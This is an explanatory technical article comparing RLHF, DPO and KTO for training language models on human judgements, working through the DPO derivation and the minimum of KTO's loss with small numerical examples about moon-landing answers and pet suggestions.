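# DPO and KTO compared with RLHF: what they optimise, what their labels cost and who uses them

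## What are RLHF, DPO and KTO?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are methods for adjusting a language model using judgements of its responses. Researchers first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, and OpenAI made it widely known with ChatGPT in 2022. DPO followed in 2023 and uses the same judgements in a simpler training procedure. KTO, introduced in 2024, can use simpler judgements. All three are applied after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

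### Pretraining, fine-tuning and why judgements come afterwards

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Picking a token, appending it and repeating the step produces a passage. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

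A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models complete the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". With only pretraining, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B already gives the correct name, George W. Bush, but then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a law about internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

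Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next step. Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on those responses, so that the model imitates them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning requires somebody to write each good response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that people can often say which of two responses is better more easily than they can write an expert one. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model towards one given answer, token by token, and never shows it a response to avoid. Judgements apply to whole responses and identify bad ones as well as good ones.

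Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT, which had RLHF after supervised fine-tuning, to a model with supervised fine-tuning alone in nearly three quarters of cases. A better-known result from the same paper is that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That is weaker evidence for the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3 had neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF.

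### The vocabulary, with one example

Lambert's lecture compares two responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". Response A is a dry sentence or two about the Apollo program. Response B is about people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. To keep the numbers small, suppose these are the only two possible responses.

- The policy is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt: say 70% for B and 30% for A.
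- The reference model is the frozen starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning: say 50% for each.
- A comparison is a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better: "B is better than A" makes B the chosen response and A the rejected one.
- A binary label is a judgement that a single response is desirable or undesirable: a thumbs-up for B from someone who never saw A.
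- A reward model is a separate network that gives a response a score: 1 for B and 0 for A.

Labellers never supply those scores. They supply comparisons, and developers need an assumption to get from one to the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

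P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives σ(1), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 11 and 10 also give 73%, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Developers train the reward model by adjusting it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The assumption does not fit every group of labellers, because no set of hidden rewards can represent a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

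### The RLHF objective

People now use "RLHF" loosely for almost any training on preferences, DPO included. In the narrower sense that makes a comparison with DPO possible, it is a two-stage method: train a reward model on comparisons, then optimise the policy against it by reinforcement learning. The second stage maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π generates, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E is the average over prompts and responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model π_ref and grows as the policy shifts towards responses that the reference model is unlikely to generate. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, a number that the developer picks.

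The moon-landing example shows the trade. B earns a reward of 1, A earns 0, and the reference model splits evenly between them.

| Policy's probability of B | KL divergence | Objective with β = 0.1 | Objective with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 88% | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

With the small β, the policy scores highest when it produces B almost every time. With the larger β, it scores highest when it produces B about 88% of the time, because beyond that the added penalty exceeds the added reward.

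Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalising a policy that gives the better response too often. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that strays far from those can score highly with bad text. Without the penalty, a policy may also collapse into repeating a few high-scoring responses.

### PPO and GRPO

Developers can't find the best policy by listing every possible response, because real responses run to hundreds of tokens. They also can't follow the gradient from the reward back through the text, because the text consists of discrete choices. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses from the model, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The standard algorithm for this in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

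PPO proceeds in rounds. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that lead to less. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each round. Once a token's probability has moved in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, since the policy generated the response, moving it further brings no gain. This limit keeps the policy near where it started the round, while the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model throughout training. PPO therefore uses four networks: the policy, reference model, reward model and value model.

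The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. GRPO drops the value model, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the responses that scored 1 get +1 and those that scored 0 get −1. That value applies to every token in the response. However, developers often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, as Lambert notes.

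Both algorithms work the same way wherever the score comes from. If developers replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, the training is still reinforcement learning, but the score no longer comes from human feedback.

### Offline and online training

PPO and GRPO normally train online, on responses sampled from the model as it changes. Offline training uses a fixed set of judged responses, which may come from an earlier version of the model or from a different model.

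During online training, a reward model usually scores the responses, so the word "online" is slightly misleading if it suggests that people judge them as training goes along. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on labellers' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can also ask labellers to rank responses from the improved policy and use the rankings to train a new reward model. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons used responses from models with supervised fine-tuning only.

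The difference between offline and online training matters when a policy develops a new habit during training. Suppose it starts to open every response with a compliment, and no response in the fixed dataset does so. Offline training then has no feedback on the habit. Online training scores the habit in the next round, but the score may be wrong because the reward model was also trained on older responses.

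Online and offline describe the training data, and most of these methods can run either way. DPO and KTO are offline in their standard forms, but researchers have built online versions of DPO that sample from the current model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also tests an offline version of PPO, which trains on a fixed dataset.

### DPO and KTO

For any reward function, a known formula gives the policy that maximises the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford rearranged this formula to give, for any policy, a reward for which that policy would be the best possible. This implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of response B, the implicit reward of B is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula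 in place of the reward model's score, and adjusts the policy to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The policy thus also serves as the reward model, and a single stage of training on a fixed set of comparisons replaces both stages of RLHF.

KTO came from Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford and the company Contextual AI. It takes binary labels, so a prompt needs only one response, and a developer who already has comparisons can split each into one desirable and one undesirable example. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. KTO aims to maximise the utility of responses, whereas DPO maximises the likelihood of people's preferences. KTO applies a curve of the general kind used in prospect theory to a response's log-probability ratio.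 Training pushes desirable responses above a reference point and undesirable ones below it, but has little effect on responses already far to the correct side. The reference point represents the policy's average drift from the reference model. Measuring this drift properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow, so KTO makes a rough estimate by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

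### Same objective, same model, same cost

Discussions of DPO or KTO as a replacement for RLHF can easily conflate three separate questions. One is whether two methods have the same objective, which is a mathematical question. Rafailov and colleagues state that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms", and readers can check that claim by working through the derivation.

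It is harder to settle whether two methods produce the same model. An objective defines the best policy, but training with limited data and a limited network may stop well short of that policy or go wrong in a way specific to the method. Ethayarajh and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the DPO paper does, describing DPO as recovering the same optimal policy as RLHF "under certain conditions".

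The methods also require labellers' time and computing, and a change in one need not change the other. DPO saves computing because it needs no reward model and no sampling during training. But it learns from the same kind of comparisons that RLHF uses to train its reward model, so switching from RLHF to DPO does not by itself reduce the number of judgements needed. KTO also changes the kind of judgement. The table gives the three methods in their standard forms.

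| Method | Label | Networks it trains | Frozen networks it uses | Samples responses during training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Comparisons, to train the reward model | Reward model, then policy; with PPO, also a value model | Reference model, and the reward model once trained | Yes |
| DPO | Comparisons | Policy | Reference model | No |
| KTO | Binary labels | Policy | Reference model | No |

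## How does DPO follow from the RLHF objective?

To derive DPO, we solve the RLHF objective for its best policy, rearrange the solution to give the reward in terms of that policy, and put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. This gives a loss to minimise on comparisons. The derivation uses only logarithms and one fact about KL divergence.

Suppose that somebody asks a language model to suggest a pet for a small flat, that the model can give only three responses, and that β is 1.

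| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hamster | 0.3 | 2 |
| Horse | 0.2 | 0 |

A policy that copies the reference model has an average reward of 1.1 and no KL penalty, so its objective is 1.1. A policy that always answers "hamster" has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.2, so its objective is 0.8. The policy with the highest objective lies between these two.

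### Step 1: find the best policy for a given reward

For one prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The average of this would be a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets were probabilities. They aren't, because they don't sum to 1. In the example they are 1.36 for cat, 2.22 for hamster and 0.20 for horse, a total of 3.78. Dividing each by the total, which mathematicians call the partition function Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

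π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the prompt, the rewards and the reference model, but not on the policy, so the policy can change only the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives cat a probability of 0.36, hamster 0.59 and horse 0.05. Its objective value is 1.33.

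With β at 10, the best policy is almost the same as the reference model, with probabilities of 49% for "cat", 33% for "hamster" and 18% for "horse". With β at 0.1, the probability of "hamster" rises to 99.99%.

This formula is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Peters and Schaal. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In the example, the low reward for "horse" is evidence against it and cuts its probability from 20% to 5%.

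Developers can't apply the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. PPO and GRPO avoid the sum by sampling, while DPO removes it in step 3.

### Step 2: write the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

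The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example, log Z(x) is 1.33.

| Response | Reference probability | Best policy | Implicit reward | Implicit reward + 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Hamster | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Horse | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.33 | 0 |

Every implicit reward is 1.33 below the original reward, so the differences between responses are the same. Hamster scores 1 more than cat on both scales. A negative implicit reward means only that the policy gives the response less often than the reference model does.

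### Step 3: put the reward into the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log(π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) )

For hamster against cat, this is σ(0.67 + 0.33), or 73%, the same as the original rewards of 2 and 1 give. The impossible sum, Z(x), has cancelled, leaving only a few probabilities that a language model can supply. Z(x) cancels only if both responses are to the same prompt, because it varies from prompt to prompt.

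Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model to show that it also works for rankings of more than two responses. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on. Both sets of rewards in the table give a 49% chance of the ranking hamster, cat, horse.

### Step 4: read off the loss

Up to this point, π* has been the best policy for the labellers' hidden reward, which nobody knows. DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place and adjusts it to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

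L = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)) ) ]

where E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset. This is the loss that trains a reward model in RLHF, applied to the implicit reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, accordingly describe DPO as a classification problem. Each comparison requires four numbers: the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference model. Each of these is a sum over the tokens in the response.

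Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer hamster to cat, as the rewards imply. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are 0, and the average loss on this pair is 0.69. If training raises hamster's implicit reward to 1 above cat's, which is the true gap, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.58. If the gap grows to 2, the loss rises to 0.66, because the policy now makes the minority's choices too improbable.

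The loss has no separate KL penalty. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the constraint enters through the reference model's probabilities. β sets its strength. To open a gap of 1 in implicit reward, training must multiply the ratio of hamster's probability to cat's by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small β lets the same labels pull the policy much further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that the dataset and β fix how far DPO's solution lies from the reference model, whereas online reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples, and some developers adjust the penalty during the run.

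### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · E[ w · (∇ log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r|x)) ]

w = σ( implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c )

Training moves against the gradient, so each comparison pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The weight w is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response would win. It starts at 0.5 for every comparison. Once the chosen response is 3 ahead, w is only 0.05 and the comparison has little further effect. If the chosen response is 3 behind, w is 0.95. (Readers who check the paper's appendix will find the two terms inside w swapped there, which would put the most weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The version in the main text is right.)

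The weight also explains where training settles. Of 100 comparisons between hamster and cat, about 73 favour hamster and 27 favour cat. When the gap reaches 1, each comparison favouring hamster has a weight of 0.27 and each one favouring cat has a weight of 0.73. The total pushes in the two directions are then equal (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the policy stops changing.

Without such a weight, training can keep lowering the log-probability of rejected responses indefinitely, since it has no lower limit. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an older method without this weight, on summarisation. The resulting model filled its summaries with dozens of repetitions of the word "when".

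The loss depends only on how the ratio between two responses' probabilities changes relative to the reference model, so the gradient doesn't guarantee that chosen responses become more probable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, stress that both responses in a pair can lose probability while their ratio shifts in favour of the chosen one. This happens even at the ideal solution in the example, where most labellers prefer cat to horse, yet cat falls from 0.5 to 0.36 because probability moves from both to hamster.

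### Why the change of variables loses nothing

DPO can only learn rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove, with two lemmas and a theorem, that this is not a restriction. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a question about pets, and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to a question about tax, gives an equivalent reward function, but adding 10 to the reward of "hamster" alone does not.

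The paper's first lemma is that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the added amount cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The second lemma is that equivalent rewards have the same best policy. Adding c to every reward multiplies every term in step 1, and therefore their total, by exp(c/β), so the probabilities don't change.

According to Theorem 1, every family of equivalent rewards includes one that DPO can express, provided that β is above zero and the reference model gives every response some probability. The proof reuses step 2, since subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward leaves an implicit reward. In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0), (11, 12, 10) and (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33) belong to one family, and DPO uses the last. Each family has exactly one such reward. If it had two, the probabilities under their policies would differ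 by the same factor for every response, and since both sets of probabilities sum to 1, that factor would have to be 1.

So in principle DPO can represent any pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the absolute level of the reward, and DPO doesn't recover it, so its rewards can't show whether the best answer about pets is better than the best answer about tax.

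### What the derivation proves

The result is about optima. It holds under these assumptions:

- The labellers' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The comparisons cover the possible responses and reveal the true rate at which people prefer one to another.
- The policy can assign any probability to any response.
- Training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Then the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises the RLHF objective for the labellers' hidden reward. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) includes a proof that perfect DPO and perfect RLHF lead to the same formula. The ratio of two responses' probabilities equals their ratio in the reference model multiplied by the 1/β power of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. For hamster and cat, with β = 1, that is 0.3/0.5 × 0.73/0.27, or about 1.6, which matches 0.59/0.36.

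The Bradley-Terry assumption requires more than a consistent ranking. Wills and colleagues express it as a condition on any three responses A, B and C: the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. If 73% of people prefer hamster to cat and 73% prefer cat to horse, then 88% must prefer hamster to horse. If the last figure were also 73%, the ranking would still be consistent, but no set of rewards would fit all three percentages. An RLHF reward model trained with Bradley-Terry has the same problem, so the assumption doesn't by itself favour DPO or RLHF.

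The assumption about the policy is more specific to DPO. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) call a policy that satisfies it tabular, because it is like a table with a separate entry for every response to every prompt. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table would need, and when it can't represent the true reward, DPO may produce a different policy from RLHF.

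Swamy and colleagues prove a version of the result that doesn't require the true preference rates. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, and the network can represent the ideal policies, then exact RLHF and exact DPO give the same solution for any set of comparisons, however small, so poor data would lead both to the same mistakes.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation also relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy gives the preferred response more often than the other one. This isn't always true. With β at 3, the best policy in the example answers "cat" 47% of the time and the preferred "hamster" only 39%, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which favours "cat". However, the substitution in step 3 doesn't depend on which response is more common. The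 implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1, and ideal DPO arrives at the same 47% and 39%. The objection is better taken as a criticism of the RLHF objective, which can make a worse response more common under either method.

### What it does not prove

Two methods can share a best policy and still rank other policies differently. The table compares three policies in the pet example, assuming equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. Higher is better for the RLHF objective, and lower is better for the DPO loss.

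| Policy | Cat | Hamster | Horse | RLHF objective | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Best policy | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| Horse almost eliminated | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.00001 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

The RLHF objective and the DPO loss both rank the same policy best, but the policy that almost never answers "horse" scores clearly better than the reference model on the RLHF objective and much worse on the DPO loss. This is because the RLHF objective averages over the policy's own responses, so a response it almost never gives has little effect, whereas the DPO loss averages over the dataset, where a minority of labellers chose the horse. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the two methods can produce different policies.

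Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Even when the networks can represent both the reward and the policy exactly, RLHF and DPO share a solution but differ in their paths towards it and in how fast they converge. They also construct a task where only a few features matter, which a reward model can exploit to learn the reward well from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

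The derivation also doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum. PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective in step 1, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO outperformed PPO in their experiments. Both methods have the same optimum, so the difference must come from the data, the networks or the training.

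## Does KTO optimise the same thing as RLHF?

KTO does not optimise the same thing as RLHF. DPO's loss comes from solving the RLHF objective for its best policy, whereas KTO's comes from a theory of how people value gains and losses. KTO keeps the reference model and the log-probability ratio, but its loss has a different minimum. If most people like a response, KTO's loss keeps falling as the response's probability rises, however slim the majority.

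### From prospect theory to a loss

In the 1992 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this curve to the way people valued gambles for money:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

The exponent and the multiplier are median values, and individuals vary. The curve has three features:

- A reference point, z₀, which separates gains from losses.
- Diminishing sensitivity. A gain of $100 has a value of 58 and a gain of $200 has a value of 106, which is less than double.
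- Loss aversion. A loss of $100 has a value of −129, so it hurts more than twice as much as the same gain pleases.

The full theory also covers how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave that part out because people who read a model's response never see the probabilities behind it.

KTO uses the log-probability ratio where prospect theory has money:

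r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The exponent in the original curve makes training numerically unstable, so KTO replaces the curve with the logistic function σ, which also flattens out in both directions. The loss for one labelled response is

λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the response is desirable

λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if it is undesirable

and training minimises the average over the dataset. Suppose that β is 0.1, z₀ is 0.5 and r is 2, meaning that training has made the response 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The response is 1.5 above the reference point, and σ(0.1 × 1.5) is 0.54. The loss is therefore 0.46 if the response is desirable and 0.54 if it is undesirable.

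In DPO, β comes from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. KTO introduces it separately, to set the steepness of the value curve. Its effect is similar in practice, because a larger β makes the curve flatten sooner and keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The weights λ_D and λ_U are meant to produce loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, which makes the curve symmetrical. They also depend on the label, not on whether the response is above or below the reference point, so a desirable response below it still gets λ_D. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_D would be 10 to 15 and λ_U would be 1. This range favours gains, the opposite of loss aversion,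 although they suggest favouring losses for tasks such as preventing toxic output. In its usual form, then, KTO takes little from prospect theory beyond a reference point and diminishing sensitivity.

### The reference point

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. KTO estimates it from a small batch by pairing each prompt with the next example's response. If three of these mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4 and 0.7, the estimate is their mean, 0.5. KTO sets a negative mean to zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative.

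The mismatch is deliberate, because datasets often contain responses picked for being especially good or bad, and their log-ratios for their own prompts are unusually large. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is still biased. They defend it partly by arguing that people's own reference points are also biased, towards whatever they have judged recently.

Other versions of KTO use other reference points. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to models that refine a whole passage in parallel, and uses the mean log-ratio of the batch's correctly matched pairs as the reference point. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to mathematical reasoning and adds a separate reference point for individual reasoning steps.

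KTO training treats the KL term z₀ as a constant and computes no gradient through it, so z₀ affects only the size of each update. Every desirable example raises the probability of its response, and every undesirable example lowers it. The KL penalty in RLHF can reverse the direction of an update once a good response has become probable enough. z₀ is therefore not equivalent to that penalty, although Ethayarajh and colleagues encourage this reading by arguing that if the model raises the probability of a desirable response in a blunt way, the KL term rises too "and no progress is made".

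### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. (The name is a play on "hardware-aware" and does not imply that the loss knows anything about people.) A loss belongs to the family if it can take this form:

1. Take the log-ratio of a response, possibly multiplied by a scaling factor.
2. Subtract a reference point, which is the average log-ratio over some distribution of responses.
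3. Apply a function that never decreases.
4. Average the results over the dataset, with weights that don't depend on the policy.

DPO qualifies as a human-aware loss, with the rejected response as the reference point and log σ as the function. PPO's clipped update also qualifies, at least for a single update with fixed reward estimates. Its function is the capped probability ratio, and its reference point is zero.

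One test for membership is to set the policy equal to the reference model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so a member's loss must be the same whichever model is used. Two older methods fail this test: conditional supervised fine-tuning, which trains on responses tagged as good or bad, and SLiC, which combines a loss on comparisons with ordinary next-token training.

The paper compares these two methods with DPO and an offline version of PPO on seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. DPO and offline PPO, the two human-aware losses, did as well as or better than the other two at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that being a human-aware loss caused the difference.

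A loss can belong to the family even if its function lacks diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion, and even a straight line qualifies. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used a straight line as the function in KTO, the trained model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 6.1. Losses in the family can also have different minima, as DPO and KTO do.

### Where KTO's loss has its minimum

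Suppose that a share p of people call a response desirable and the rest call it undesirable. Write s for σ(β(r − z₀)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the response becomes more probable. With both weights at 1, the expected loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p − (2p − 1)s

This loss is linear in s, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. The minimum is at s = 1, which requires an infinite log-ratio, if p is above one half, and at s = 0 if p is below one half. A response that 51% of people like therefore has the same target as one that 99% like.

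By contrast, a classifier trained with log-loss has an expected loss of −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = p. At that minimum, the scaled log-ratio β(r − z₀) equals the log-odds of p.

| Share who call the response desirable | Log-loss settles at β(r − z₀) = | KTO's loss pushes it towards |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1.0 | −∞ |
| 51% | 0.04 | +∞ |
| 73% | 1.0 | +∞ |
| 99% | 4.6 | +∞ |

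Unequal weights move KTO's cut-off from one half to λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U). With λ_D at 2 and λ_U at 1, any response that more than a third of people like counts as good. The weights can therefore correct for missing labels. If 60% of people like a response but the dataset has lost nine tenths of its desirable labels, only 13% of the remaining labels are desirable. Raising λ_D to 10 lowers the cut-off to 9%, so the response counts as good again.

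A real policy can't raise the implied reward of every good response to infinity, because its probabilities must sum to 1. In the pet example with β at 1, suppose that 90% of people like "hamster", 70% like "cat" and 10% like "horse", with equal numbers of labels for each. KTO settles at 71% for "hamster", 29% for "cat" and zero for "horse". If the share who like "horse" rises to 45%, KTO's solution stays the same, whereas RLHF with the log-odds as rewards would raise "horse" from 0.6% to 4%. KTO's solution also depends on the mix of the data. With twice as many labels for "hamster" as for each of the others, it gives "hamster" every time. Under ideal conditions, DPO's solution doesn't depend on the number of comparisons for each pair.

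Training normally stops well short of these end points, but the shape of the loss still matters in practice. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 11 points.

The straight line does have one advantage when labels are noisy. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, a response with 73% approval appears to have 64%. This lowers the log-loss target from 1.0 to 0.57 but leaves KTO's target unchanged. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that a loss whose minimum is immune to such noise cannot also be relied on to recover the true probability. They also find that the advantage is smaller than it looks, because log-loss still puts each example on the correct side of one half, and a large network can overfit to wrong labels under either kind of loss.

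Improving a model may not require recovering the probabilities. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply losses shaped like KTO's to comparisons. They prove that the learned rewards rank responses correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough for the policy to earn more true reward on average than the reference model. This guarantee is much weaker than reaching the RLHF optimum, and it relies on comparisons between responses, whereas each KTO label concerns a single response.

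### A log-loss classifier as an alternative

In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) build a training method from the log-loss classifier. It uses the same labels as KTO and treats the implicit reward as the classifier's score. Their main theorem is that, for a chosen and a rejected response, the classifier's loss is always greater than the DPO loss, so reducing the classifier's loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

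The ceiling can be far above the DPO loss. If the implicit rewards are 1 and −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's loss is 0.63. If they are 11 and 9, the DPO loss is unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards, but the classifier's loss is 9. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift from every reward, ideally the midpoint between the two. Here the midpoint is 10, and subtracting it brings the classifier's loss back to 0.63. In practice they use a running average for the whole dataset. This shift has much the same role as z₀ in KTO.

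The second correction accounts for differences between the prompts in the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. If a model writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will be on writing and most thumbs-down labels on code, so a classifier could learn to give code low scores in general. To counter this, the method gives more weight to thumbs-down examples whose prompts resemble those in the thumbs-up data.

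This upper bound has a different minimum from the loss it bounds. Suppose that 73% of labellers prefer "hamster" to "cat", and that a developer splits each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable example. "Hamster" is then desirable 73% of the time and "cat" 27% of the time, so the classifier puts "hamster" 1 above the shift and "cat" 1 below it, a gap of 2. DPO settles at a gap of 1, while KTO, given the same split examples, keeps widening the gap.

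Another line of theory leads to the same contrast between the two losses. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment losses as measures of how far apart the distributions of good and bad responses are. It finds that KTO's loss estimates the total variation distance and the classifier's loss estimates the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the solutions. The solution for total variation depends only on whether a response is more common among the good or the bad responses, while the solution for Jensen-Shannon is the log of the ratio between the two frequencies.

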